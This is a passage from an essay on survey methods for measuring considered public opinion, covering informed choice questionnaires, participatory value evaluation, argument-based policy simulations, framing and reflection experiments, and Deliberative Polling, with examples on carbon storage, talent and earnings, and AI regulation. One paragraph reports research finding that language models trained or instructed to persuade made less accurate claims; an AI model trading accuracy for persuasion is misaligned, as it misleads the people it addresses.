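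Showing totals may also push people to decide by adding up scores when they would otherwise have decided differently. The rise from 57 to 68 per cent in the Dutch survey could mean that totals helped people keep track of their own views or that people took the highest number to be the right answer. But in van Knippenberg and Daamen's survey, only about half chose their highest-scoring pair when shown the totals, so the pressure can't have been overwhelming. It would help to ask the other half why they departed from their totals, because some may have had a principle in mind and others may have lost track.

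The totals also depend on how a committee divides up the consequences. If the card for the buses replaced "fewer cars in town" with "less noise" and "cleaner air", the resident might give each +4. The buses would then total +5 and beat the bypass, although nothing about the buses has changed. The 1983 card for gas had separate statements about climate change, air pollution and acid rain, each describing a slight effect of burning gas. These are different harms, but a committee could equally have put them in a single statement about pollution, and gas might then have scored better.

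Leaving facts out can matter even more. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen describe an American survey in which half the respondents received some information about prices and emissions before choosing the best way to address global warming. Of those who didn't receive it, 49 per cent chose renewable energy and 6 per cent chose carbon storage, compared with 25 and 16 per cent of those who did. Information about reliability, effects on the landscape or the risk of leaks might have changed people's choices in other ways.

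The usual safeguard against biased information is a committee whose members disagree. For the carbon storage ICQ, fourteen experts from government, industry, research institutes and an environmental group supplied the information, and a second committee checked the wording and judged it impartial. This second committee included two people from Shell and several government officials, but nobody from an environmental organisation. One member had also helped to select the options. This doesn't show that the information was biased, but a sceptical reader could reasonably ask for a different committee.

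The experts also decided that people should choose only among forms of carbon storage, so respondents could not choose alternatives such as wind power. Between 1.4 and 6.4 per cent of respondents found any given technology so unacceptable that they would consider taking action against it. The researchers concluded that few Dutch people would object, but these figures leave out people who found a technology unacceptable but would not consider acting against it. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen acknowledged that respondents might grade the technologies differently if they compared them with other sources of energy. In a later survey, de Best-Waldhober, Daamen and colleagues had 971 people choose among seven ways of reducing emissions (*Informed public opinions on CCS in comparison to other mitigation options*, 2009).

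### Participatory value evaluation

A more recent method, *participatory value evaluation* (PVE), puts respondents in the position of a government with a limited budget. In *An introduction to Participatory Value Evaluation*, Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2019) argue that people want different things as citizens than as consumers. Californians, for example, voted overwhelmingly to ban battery eggs while these were the eggs they bought most. Respondents therefore see a list of public projects with their costs and effects, and choose the package they think the government should carry out.

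In the first PVE, 2,900 Dutch people considered flood protection along the river Waal. One version gave respondents 700 million euros to spend, and another let them raise or lower taxes. At each of four places they could strengthen the dikes, or strengthen them less and give the river more room to flood safely. The second plan was just as safe and better for wildlife and recreation, but it cost more. A majority preferred it at all four places, and people who lived near the river made similar choices to everyone else. At one of the places the second plan would have forced households to move, and a substantial number of people gave this as their reason for choosing the first plan.

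In a PVE, researchers infer how much weight respondents give to each effect from the packages they choose, rather than asking them to rate each consequence. Respondents are also asked to explain their choices in writing. In the flood study, some wrote that giving the river more room would look better. Such explanations can reveal considerations that the designers left out, which is harder in an ICQ because respondents rate only the consequences on the card.

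About 20 per cent of respondents handed their choice to someone else. They could pick an expert or, in the version with adjustable taxes, a group of fellow citizens. The survey company paid them less if they did, so that delegating would not be an easy way to earn the full fee. The option to delegate seems useful for moral surveys too, because it gives people without a view an alternative to making one up. But someone who lets an expert decide has not made a considered judgement, so researchers should report such answers separately.

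Researchers have since used PVE for other subjects. *Participatory Value Evaluation* (Mouter, Koster and Dekker, 2019), a study of urban transport, found that people valued safety and improvements for cyclists and pedestrians above shorter car journeys, and cared about how fairly the benefits are spread across places (spatial equality). Boxebeld, Mouter and van Exel (2023) discuss PVE's use in health policy in *Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE)*. Populytics, a Dutch company where Mouter also works, has run a PVE for a government ministry, with residents advising on ten possible measures.

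Participants can still misinterpret the information they read, and its framing can sway them, as Nouws notes in *Meeting the demand for information provision by participants in Participatory Value Evaluation*. One check is to ask participants about the survey itself. In *It should be relevant, reliable and feasible*, De Ruijter, van Exel and Mouter (2026) wrote 13 statements for this purpose, on matters such as whether the information was clear and complete. They tried them on 1,020 people who had just chosen between packages of measures against a future pandemic. Less educated participants rated the survey more highly. As with the self-reports in the Dutch energy survey, a favourable rating may not mean that someone has understood and used the information.

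### From energy policy to moral questions

Researchers in Michigan applied the approach to assisted suicide in the 1990s. Swanbrow's *Survey will solicit opinions on assisted suicide* reports that the principal investigator, Jerald Bachman, compared most polls on the subject to a "pop quiz". His team planned instead to give people background information and plenty of time to consider and discuss the issues. The University of Michigan's *Most Michigan doctors, public support physician-assisted suicide* (2006) reports that when 998 members of the public had to choose between closely regulated assisted suicide and a complete ban, 66 per cent chose legalisation and 26 per cent the ban.

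De Best-Waldhober and Daamen list the Michigan research among the studies in which informed and uninformed opinions differed less than they did on energy. This may be because people had already heard most of the facts on the news, or because their disagreement did not depend on facts about consequences. For example, a person who believes that doctors must never help to end a life has little reason to change her mind when she learns how many patients would ask for help.

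The options offered still made a large difference. The team also surveyed 1,119 doctors, of whom 37 per cent wanted to ban assisted suicide when the only alternative was regulated legalisation. Later in the questionnaire, the doctors could also choose to have no law and leave the matter to doctors and patients or to the medical profession. Support for a ban then fell to 17 per cent and support for a law permitting assisted suicide fell from 56 to 40 per cent, while 37 per cent preferred no law. A survey with only the first two options would have made many doctors seem more in favour of a ban than they were.

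An ICQ could help with the factual part of the question "Is it just that people born with greater talent earn more?" Someone may answer yes because she believes that hospitals would otherwise run out of surgeons. A committee could tell her what economists know about how pay affects training and effort, and where they disagree. It could then offer her several tax policies to choose from. Her answer might change if it depended on a false belief about surgeons.

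But her choice of policy might not show what she thinks is just. She might consider the extra income unjust and still vote to leave taxes alone because she expects every remedy to do more harm. The ICQ would group her with people who see no injustice. A researcher could avoid this by asking about justice and policy separately.

Disagreement is harder to deal with when two people accept every statement on the cards. One thinks a surgeon has a right to whatever patients freely pay for his skill, and the other thinks nobody has a special claim to the rewards of a lucky birth. Neither claim describes a consequence. The committee could add "Talented people would keep less of what they have earned", but the second person would object to "earned" and might propose "what luck has given them" instead. The committee could print both versions, as its Dutch predecessor did with conflicting expert estimates.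 Respondents would then have to weigh two moral arguments, and they could not tell which was better by rating the consequences of a tax.

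## Showing respondents the reasons on each side

When two people accept the same facts and still disagree about what is just, a survey can show each of them the other's reasons. According to Participedia's *Public Consultation Survey* (2023), American pollsters have run such surveys since the 1990s. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, the largest such programme, has covered more than 300 policy proposals. Respondents work through the material alone and online, so a survey takes a few months to prepare and run, whereas a citizens' assembly can take over a year.

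### The policymaking simulation

The programme's surveys put respondents in the position of an elected official. According to Voice of the People's *What is a Policymaking Simulation?*, respondents read a short briefing on a problem and a proposal, evaluate arguments for and against the proposal, and then recommend what their representatives should do. The Program for Public Consultation's *What is Public Consultation?* explains that policymakers and advocates from different sides can propose the wording and must approve it.

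Here people rate whole arguments, which may appeal to a principle, whereas in an ICQ they rate consequences. In a survey about AI, for example, 66 per cent found convincing the argument that letting the government demand a company's training data at will would violate the principles of the American constitution.

That survey is the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which 1,202 adults from opt-in online panels completed between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The response rate was 7.9 per cent, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the population. The briefing described benefits of AI, such as earlier detection of tumours, and worries about it, such as biased decisions and systems that escape human control. It explained that a government can act after a product has harmed people or try to prevent the harm, as it does by testing new drugs.

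Under the main proposal, new AI programs would have to pass tests for legal compliance, data security and bias before banks, employers, health insurers and others could use them for decisions that greatly affect people's lives. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides. The table shows the share who found each argument very or somewhat convincing.

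| For testing | Convincing | Against testing | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | 83% | Government should wait for clear evidence of harm, because caution hurts innovation | 60% |
| Companies cut corners to beat competitors | 84% | Industry can set standards faster than government | 64% |
| A faulty program wrongly accused thousands of benefit fraud | 84% | Existing laws already make companies liable | 62% |
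| Insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 82% | Companies lose customers if they harm them | 59% |
| AI programs treat minorities, older people and women worse | 77% | Officials would put their own bias into the tests | 69% |

In the end, 79 per cent favoured the proposal and 20 per cent opposed it. Support was 84 per cent among Republicans, 81 per cent among Democrats and 63 per cent among independents. Just before this, respondents had rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and 70 per cent had chosen 6 or more. So at least 9 per cent of the sample favoured a proposal they had rated no better than tolerable.

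Eighty-three per cent of people found the first argument for testing convincing and 60 per cent found the first argument against it convincing, so at least 43 per cent must have found both convincing. A poll that recorded only final answers would not have shown this.

The arguments for testing did better in every pair. They may have been stronger or better written, or most respondents may have already agreed with them and rated them generously. There is some reason to suspect the writing. The argument about benefit fraud has 77 words and describes people who lost their wages and their homes, while the argument paired with it has 57 words, no example, and the word "hiccups" for the likely problems. An argument in favour also comes first for every proposal that has arguments, and the methods description does not mention randomising the order.

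Experts from each side reviewed the text for balance, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But an expert who checks that their own side's case is accurate may not notice that the other side's is more vivid.

### The same proposals without arguments

In February 2026 the programme asked a national sample of 2,509 adults about similar proposals without showing them any arguments. The table compares the results, from the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with those from 2025.

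| Proposal | In favour after reading arguments, 2025 | In favour without arguments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for new AI programs | 79% | 78% |
| Labels on realistic fake images and videos | 80% | 86% |
| No such fakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 82% |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% | 79% |

In 2025, support for testing was almost the same, and support for the other proposals was two to six points lower. If the arguments had pushed people towards regulation, support should have been higher. This suggests that the more vivid writing on one side did not produce the large majority for testing.

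The comparison is rough, however. The two groups answered six months apart, and the wording differed. The 2025 treaty proposal, for example, mentioned inspections by a United Nations agency, which may have put some people off. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) also notes that the programme chose its 2026 questions because earlier surveys with arguments had found support for them in both parties. Proposals that lose support once people hear the objections would therefore be missing from the 2026 survey. Totals can also look similar because people changed sides in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

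### One side, the other side, or both

Experiments that randomly assign people to different arguments give better evidence. An early method was the counter-argument technique, which Sniderman and Piazza (1993) used in surveys of white Americans about racial policy. The interviewer asks for a position, raises an objection to it and asks again. A substantial share of respondents changed sides. Some may have been persuaded, while others may have assumed the interviewer wanted a different answer. To estimate how many changed their answer out of politeness, a researcher could give some respondents an objection without content, such as "some people see this differently".

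The AI survey of 2025 also included counter-arguments. In the part on campaign advertisements, 53 per cent of respondents found it convincing that defamation law already covers fake videos of opponents. They then read the reply that defamation cases about politicians are nearly impossible to win, which 82 per cent found convincing. The survey labelled only two arguments as counter-arguments, and both supported regulation. In the part on autonomous weapons, the counter-argument was the last thing respondents read before deciding on the proposal.

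Political scientists call an argument that emphasises one aspect of an issue a *frame*. In one experiment, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked respondents whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Some heard about the importance of free speech, some about the risk of violence, and some about both. People who heard one frame moved towards the side it favoured. Those who heard both were more likely to choose the answer that fitted their general political principles.

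Chong and Druckman (2007) used a similar question about a rally and another about limits on urban growth, and varied the strength of the frames and how often people encountered them. They had first asked other people to rate the frames to identify strong and weak ones. Strength mattered more than repetition. Strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out, but a strong frame still moved opinion when a weak one opposed it, and a weak frame could damage its own side. So giving each side two arguments does not guarantee balance, and adding a weak argument to make the numbers equal may hurt the side it is meant to support.

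Outside a survey, people rarely read both sides equally. In an experiment on health care policy that let participants choose their own information over time, the first frame they encountered dominated their opinions, and they rejected later ones. A questionnaire that presents both sides together avoids this problem, but in a real campaign many people will hear one side first and then stop listening.

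### Whether people recognise the other side's reasons

Someone can rate ten arguments without understanding any of them. One way to check for understanding is to ask why a person might hold a given view. In *Do Inequalities in Factual Policy Knowledge Matter?*, Dias calls the perceived link between a value and a policy opinion a *policy rationale*. In November 2023 he asked 2,000 American adults about opinions on ten issues, including progressive taxation, abortion and marijuana. Respondents set aside their own beliefs and picked the likely reasons for an opinion from a short list of values such as tradition, compassion and the security of the country. They could also pick none.

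Most of the links respondents made between values and opinions were plausible. They thought that people who support progressive taxes value compassion and equality of wealth, and that people who want to legalise marijuana value tolerance. More educated respondents made much the same links as less educated ones. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in education changed the link between compassion and moving money away from the police by less than seven percentage points. People who held a value and people who rejected it also largely agreed about which opinions it supports.

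This is encouraging, because it suggests that people who disagree about a policy often recognise each other's reasons. But recognising a reason is easier than understanding it. For example, respondents linked gun control with tolerance, although it is unclear why a tolerant person should want to restrict guns. Dias suspects they were relying on what they knew about Democrats, who tend to favour both. He also compared groups without deciding which links were correct, so groups that agreed could have been making the same mistakes. And people who recognised one reason were only somewhat more likely to recognise another, so a survey would need to check each reason separately.

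### A page of reasons about talent and earnings

The following page, invented for illustration, could come before the question "Is it just that people born with greater talent earn more?" It would begin, "Talent here means abilities people are born with, apart from any effort they make."

| Reasons to think it just | Reasons to think it unjust |
|---|---|
| People's abilities are part of who they are. If others freely pay a gifted singer to perform, she has wronged nobody, and it is fair that she keeps what they chose to give her. | Nobody chooses the talents they are born with. When two people work equally hard, it is unfair that one of them ends up with less money only because he was less lucky at birth. |
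| Pay should reflect what someone contributes. A gifted surgeon who saves more patients than her colleagues has done more for others, and so she deserves a greater reward, however she came by her skill. | Income pays for food, housing and a secure old age, which everyone needs. A gift for singing or surgery does not make one person's needs more important, so it should not bring more money. |

Each reason is 34 words long. Equal length prevents one side from gaining support just by including more detail, and respondents may also take a longer text as a sign that its side has more in its favour. Equal length doesn't make the reasons equally strong, and only a trial with readers can establish whether they are.

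The reasons should appear in random order, because people may remember the last one best or judge the later ones by the first. If the sides alternate, either side can start and the two reasons on each side can appear in either order, which gives eight versions. Suppose 60 per cent of respondents answer "just" when the first reason they see supports it, and 50 per cent do when the first reason is for the other side. The researcher should report the ten-point difference as well as the average of 55 per cent. She would need several hundred people in each group, since even with 400 in each, chance alone can produce a difference of seven points.

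None of the reasons mentions a philosopher, an economist or what most people believe. A respondent who read that Rawls considered talent undeserved might defer to him as a famous philosopher without weighing the reason he gave. Experts can help with the facts, but respondents should be able to judge a moral reason directly.

People who hold each view should confirm that the reasons on their own side are ones they would actually give. They should also be able to object if the other side's text misdescribes them. A defender of high pay might dislike the word "lucky", for instance, because it makes a person's abilities sound like lottery winnings. The approvers should include ordinary people with firm views, since philosophers might approve a subtle argument that hardly anyone outside a university would offer or follow.

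After answering, respondents could pick from a longer list the reasons that each side would give, as in Dias's survey. The list might include "Talented people usually work harder", which was not on the page they read. Someone who picks it has probably confused talent with effort, and may have answered a different question from the one asked.

### Positions that the page leaves out

The page does not include the argument that talented people would work less if they earned less, because that depends on facts about behaviour. But a follower of Rawls might think that justice permits the higher earnings because they encourage work that benefits the worst off, and she would not find that reason on the page. The page also omits the view that only actions can be just or unjust, and that the distribution of talent is neither because nobody brought it about. Respondents should at least be able to write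 down a missing reason, and if many write the same one, the drafters should add it.

The AI survey had a similar gap. None of its ten arguments expressed the view that no program should ever decide who gets medical treatment, however well it does on a test. A person who holds this view could have favoured testing as better than nothing. She could also have opposed it as too weak, and would then have been counted with people who want less regulation.

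Two polls by campaigning organisations show how much people's answers can depend on the options offered. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in the United States. When a proposed local data centre came with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent wanted to keep it out. With safety rules attached, opposition fell to 38 per cent. In Australia, the Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that 69 per cent chose strict AI rules over minimal ones after the researchers removed a balanced option. Readers cannot tell from that figure alone how many of the 69 per cent would have preferred the balanced option.

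### Revealing a view or creating one

Researchers who show respondents balanced reasons usually hope to learn what those respondents would think on reflection. A sceptic could reply that many respondents had no view beforehand and formed one only because of the reasons they read. Sniderman and Theriault's results count against the strongest version of this objection, because answers that fit people's existing principles cannot come entirely from the reasons they were shown. But their method works best when respondents already have principles that bear on the question. Someone who has never wondered whether people deserve their talents, for example, may have no principle that settles it.

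A researcher can measure the page's effect by randomly assigning people to read different things. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people.

| What people read before the talent question | Share who answer "just" |
|---|---|
| No reasons | 58% |
| The two reasons for "just" | 67% |
| The two reasons for "unjust" | 46% |
| All four reasons | 55% |
| Four reasons by a different team of drafters | 54% |

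The one-sided pages move opinion a long way, so many people are open to persuasion. The two balanced pages give almost the same result, although different teams wrote them. A researcher could say with some confidence that, after reading the main reasons, a small majority considers the higher earnings just. If the other team's page had produced 41 per cent, the majority would depend on who wrote the page, and it would be wrong to report either figure as the public's considered judgement.

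Researchers also need the group that reads nothing, because without it they couldn't tell whether 55 per cent reflects the reasons or what people already thought. The programme's 2025 survey reported no such group, so its results can only be compared with those of a different survey six months later.

Similar results from two pages would not fully answer the sceptic. Both teams might have overlooked the same reason, or both pages might have led people without a view to form the same one. But a view that someone forms while reading can still be a considered judgement, even if she didn't hold it the day before. The pollster should publish the reasons in full along with the result. Outsiders can count the words on each side and notice which arguments come first only because the programme publishes its questionnaires.

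### Arguments written by AI

Writing several versions of every argument used to take a long time. A language model can now produce dozens of versions of the same length and reading level in a few minutes, and researchers can show each respondent a random selection. The results then depend less on one writer's wording.

In three experiments with 4,829 people, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that messages written by language models changed views on policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. Messages written by members of the public were about as effective. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied almost 77,000 people's conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it how to persuade increased it by up to 27 per cent. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they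 also made its claims less accurate.

For a survey, the drafters should therefore ask the model to state each reason clearly and accurately rather than as persuasively as possible, and use the same instructions for both sides. The model may still write a better case for one side, for instance because it was trained on more good writing in favour of that side. People who hold each view need to approve these texts as well, and it would help to publish the instructions and every version that respondents might see.

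Drafters of a balanced page should try it on human readers before using it, rather than rely on models to predict how readers will react to the arguments. For *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about health care, surveillance and zoning, and asked how their opinions would change if certain facts were different. From the interviews, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly inferred what someone thought about 75 per cent of the time, but predicted the changes within a set margin only 63 per cent of the time. When 13 of the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 85 per cent of the time on both tasks. Newer models may do better, but drafters need to know how far each argument moves people, and GPT-4o predicted this less well than what people already thought.

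## Whether reflection and discussion change people's answers

Respondents can read balanced arguments and still give the first answer that occurred to them. Researchers have therefore tried giving people more time, making them justify their answers, and having them discuss the question with others. Extra time seems to change answers very little. Discussion changes them much more, although it is hard to show that it makes them better.

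### More time to think

Many experiments on moral reflection test a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. He holds that quick emotional reactions make people reject harming anyone, while slower reasoning about costs and benefits can lead them to accept a harm that saves more lives. If he is right, reflection should, for example, make people more willing to approve of a mother who smothers her crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill everyone in hiding.

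Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tried to make people more reflective with three puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs five cents, not ten. Half the participants solved the puzzles before judging three dilemmas about killing to save lives, and half solved them afterwards. According to *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024), those who did the puzzles first rated the killings 3.77 on average, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and the others rated them 3.25. About 90 people took part, and the difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

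Most later attempts to repeat the result failed. Pereira describes one with about 300 people, where the averages were 3.19 and 2.99, and a smaller one with a slight difference in the opposite direction. Greene's team repeated its result in 2014 with another dilemma, but by Pereira's figures that comparison involved only 17 people. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts and records both as failures.

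The same 2012 paper had a second experiment that matters more for surveys, but two later attempts to replicate its result failed. People read about a brother and sister, both consenting adults, who have sex, and then read either a strong or a weak argument that this was acceptable. Some answered at once and others had to think first. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people who had time to think. This suggested, as a survey designer would hope, that people can tell good arguments from bad ones if they aren't rushed. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports the two failed replications, with 347 and 717 Czech students. In the larger one, the strong argument had a very small advantage, which was no greater for students who had two minutes to think.

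Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, gave four trolley-type dilemmas to more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. In one experiment, some people had to answer quickly and others had to wait. In a second, some had to do a demanding mental task while answering. None of this affected their moral judgements or how much money they gave to charity.

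These experiments compare seconds of thought with minutes, so they provide little evidence about the effect of considering a question for weeks. Trolley problems also give readers all the facts and make the main reason on each side easy to see, so a second minute of thought may only repeat the first. Extra time could be more useful when people have new facts or unfamiliar arguments to think about.

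### Philosophers asked to reflect

Professional philosophers ought to be better than most people at using time to think. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of dilemmas to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. One dilemma was the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway boxcar. In the other, someone can stop the boxcar by pushing a man into its path or dropping him through a trapdoor. The researchers asked half of the participants for considered responses, told them to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case, and made them wait 15 seconds. These participants took about twice as long over each case as the others.

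Participants rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on a seven-point scale of badness when they saw that case first, but 4.2 when they had just judged the case of pushing or dropping. The effect was about as large for philosophers as for other academics, and asking participants to reflect did not reduce it. Specialists in ethics were no less affected than other philosophers, and may have been more affected.

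The experiment on communist reporters showed that an order effect isn't always a mistake. But when two groups that differ only in what they saw beforehand give the same act different average ratings, the ratings can't both be right.

Reflection did change some answers. People who received the instructions were less likely to give both dilemmas the same rating (39 per cent did, compared with 54 per cent of the rest), but the order of the dilemmas affected their ratings just as much. A pollster who checked only whether reflection had changed people's answers would have concluded that it worked and missed the order effect.

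Wording had an even larger effect. Participants could either save some of the people in danger for certain or gamble on saving everyone. When the options described how many would die, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble, but when they described the same outcomes as lives saved, 32 per cent did. One defence of these answers is that "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should affect the second question as much as the first. But participants' second answers moved towards those that the opposite wording usually produces.

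Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results and are still inclined to think that the most expert philosophers would resist such influences. They may be right, but a survey of the public cannot rely on having respondents with that much expertise.

### Having to give reasons

Some philosophers dismiss experiments on people's intuitions because they think participants answer too hastily. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested this objection on more than 1,800 people. They made some participants wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, promised others double pay for a right answer, told others they would have to explain their answers in detail, and gave others a mathematical puzzle first. They compared these groups with people who simply answered. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed any sign of a difference, and in both, the people encouraged to reflect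 agreed less with the answer most philosophers accept.

None of the four cases in these experiments called for a moral judgement. One was about whether a woman knows the time if she reads it from a stopped clock that happens to be right. The others were about a student who gets a date right without confidence, a film executive's knowledge of a policy's side effects, and whom the name "Gödel" refers to. The results therefore bear only indirectly on moral surveys. The researchers also measured success by agreement with philosophers, which would not work for the talent question because philosophers disagree about it.

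Asking people for reasons does seem to affect their moral judgements. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) used 12 stories, each in four versions that varied whether an action would cause or prevent harm to someone close at hand, and whether it would do more good than harm overall. This allowed the researchers to measure separately how closely people follow moral norms, such as the rule against killing, and how much they respond to overall consequences. Trolley problems don't separate the two.

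Some participants were told to trust their gut reactions. Others had to think of reasons for their answers, and knew they would have to explain some of them at the end. The measure of sensitivity to norms runs from 0 to 1.

| Experiment | Participants | Gut reaction | Thinking about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American online workers | 165 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| American students | 249 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
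| British online workers | 503 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Once the researchers excluded a few very slow participants, the groups took about the same amount of time. In the third experiment, another group had to think about their gut feelings instead of reasons, and scored 0.59. So the search for reasons, rather than the amount of thinking, seems to have made the difference. Under Greene's theory, attention to consequences should have increased, but it did so in only one of the three experiments.

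The people who looked for reasons may not have judged better. "You mustn't kill" is easy to state and to defend to a stranger, so people who expect to explain themselves may prefer it for that reason. Kneer and colleagues cite a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which concludes that people who expect to justify a judgement tend to consider more evidence and anticipate objections, but that this expectation can also make some biases worse.

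The order of the tasks matters too. Ng and colleagues describe experiments by Stanley and others in which people decided a dilemma, then evaluated reasons for or against their decision, and rarely changed it. Respondents to a survey on talent and earnings should therefore give the best reason on each side before answering, since someone who has already ticked "just" will probably look for ways to defend that answer.

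### How a Deliberative Poll works

Kneer and colleagues tested reflection in a thin sense, which requires only attention and effort. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, by contrast, argues that finding out what people would say on careful consideration requires a dialogue with them, in which the researcher varies the examples and draws out what their answers imply.

Even a short discussion may change moral answers. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, put a trolley dilemma to 119 female students in Japan. The share who would sacrifice one person to save several was 52.9 per cent when they answered quickly, 43.7 per cent after deliberation and 37.0 per cent after a group discussion. Greene's theory predicts that the share would rise. But this was one small, unusual sample, and people in a free discussion may follow whoever speaks first.

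The American political scientist James Fishkin designed *Deliberative Polling* to give a random sample of the public a more structured discussion. It usually works like this:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the population and ask for their opinions on a set of proposals.
2. They invite these people to an event and send them briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers from different sides check the materials beforehand.
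3. At the event, participants talk in small groups, to which the organisers assign them at random. Trained moderators keep the discussion going and don't give their own views.
4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and everyone meets to hear the answers.
5. Participants privately fill in the original questionnaire again. They don't have to reach agreement.

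A comparison group answers the same questions without attending. This shows whether opinions would have changed anyway, for example in response to the news. Because the questionnaire is private, someone who kept quiet in her group, or agreed out of politeness, can still record what she thinks.

Fishkin's method is much more expensive than a questionnaire that people complete alone. Discussion is also not always better, as the comparison of focus groups with ICQs on carbon storage showed.

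### America in One Room

The best-known Deliberative Poll is *America in One Room*, which took place over a long weekend in Texas in September 2019. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 523 registered voters from 47 states, and another 844 people formed the comparison group. The participants discussed immigration, health care, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy.

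Before the discussions, participants rated 49 proposals, and Republicans and Democrats were extremely far apart on 26 of them. According to Stanford News (2021), the parties had moved closer on 22 of the 26 by the end, and the movement was statistically significant on 19 of these. Some of the changes were very large. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants also came to dislike the other party much less.

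The researchers contacted both groups again about a year later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found that the groups differed significantly in how they intended to vote and how they did vote. They attribute these differences to the participants' greater engagement with politics. The changes in opinion seem to have lasted less well. PolicyEd (2022), a teaching site, describes the moderation of political attitudes as a short-run effect and asks students why participants "ultimately went back to their old views".

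Fishkin's team has since moved much of its work online. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, describes a larger experiment in which software moderated the discussions, with a follow-up at the midterm elections a year later. Because software can moderate many groups at once, the researchers ask whether the benefits could reach far more voters.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has also held online forums about AI with Meta. In 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Majorities accepted that a chatbot could use a person's past conversations, or seem human, as long as users knew about it. Almost 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part in a second forum in 2024 on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. In late 2025 the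 lab held a forum for several companies on agents, and participants from India and the United States were more comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks than for medical or financial ones.

### Whether the new answers are better

People who treat the results of a Deliberative Poll as considered judgements assume that taking part changes people's answers, that it does so because they learn relevant facts and weigh reasons they had not considered, and that the new answers are better than the old ones. They conclude that the final answers are a better guide to what the public ought to think, or at least to what it would think under good conditions.

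There is good evidence that taking part changes the answers of people who attend, but it is less clear that everyone else would change as much. In an invented example, organisers invite 100 people and 25 come. Of those 25, 40 per cent change their minds, but only 10 per cent of the other 75 would have done so, because they are more set in their views. The organisers would observe a change of 40 per cent, but the figure for all 100 would be 17.5 per cent. A comparison group doesn't solve this problem, because it shows what happens to people who stay at home, not what would have happened if they had attended. Defenders reply that organisers pay participants and cover their travel, and can check whether those who come resemble the population in age, education, party and initial opinions. This helps, but two people who match on all of these can still differ in how willing they are to change their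 minds.

Researchers know less about why people's answers change. In a 2003 study of an Australian citizens' jury on a road through a rainforest, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that most of the change came while jurors were gathering information, before the formal discussion. If that is typical, a good booklet might achieve much of what a weekend of discussion does. But David Sanders (2012) tested five explanations, including learning, for the changes in a Europe-wide Deliberative Poll and found none convincing. Gastil (2018) notes in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* that researchers publish more than 300 articles a year on deliberation without an integrated theory of its benefits.

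Larry Diamond, one of the organisers of America in One Room, emphasised empathy. Stanford News reports that attitudes shifted as participants learned how a policy would affect others in the room. Participants can learn relevant reasons this way. For example, a Republican who meets an immigrant family may understand for the first time what deportation would do to them. But people who would suffer from the opposite policy may not be in the room, or may tell their story less well.

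Group pressure could also explain some of the results. If Republicans and Democrats sit in the same small groups, and everyone moves towards the middle of their group to avoid conflict, the parties will move closer together even if nobody has learned anything. Pressure to agree can also change overall support for a view. Suppose 60 per cent of a population thinks it is just for talented people to earn more, and organisers divide a sample into random groups of eleven. About three quarters of the groups will start with a majority who hold that view. If everyone then adopted the view of their group's initial majority, support would rise from 60 to about 75 per cent.

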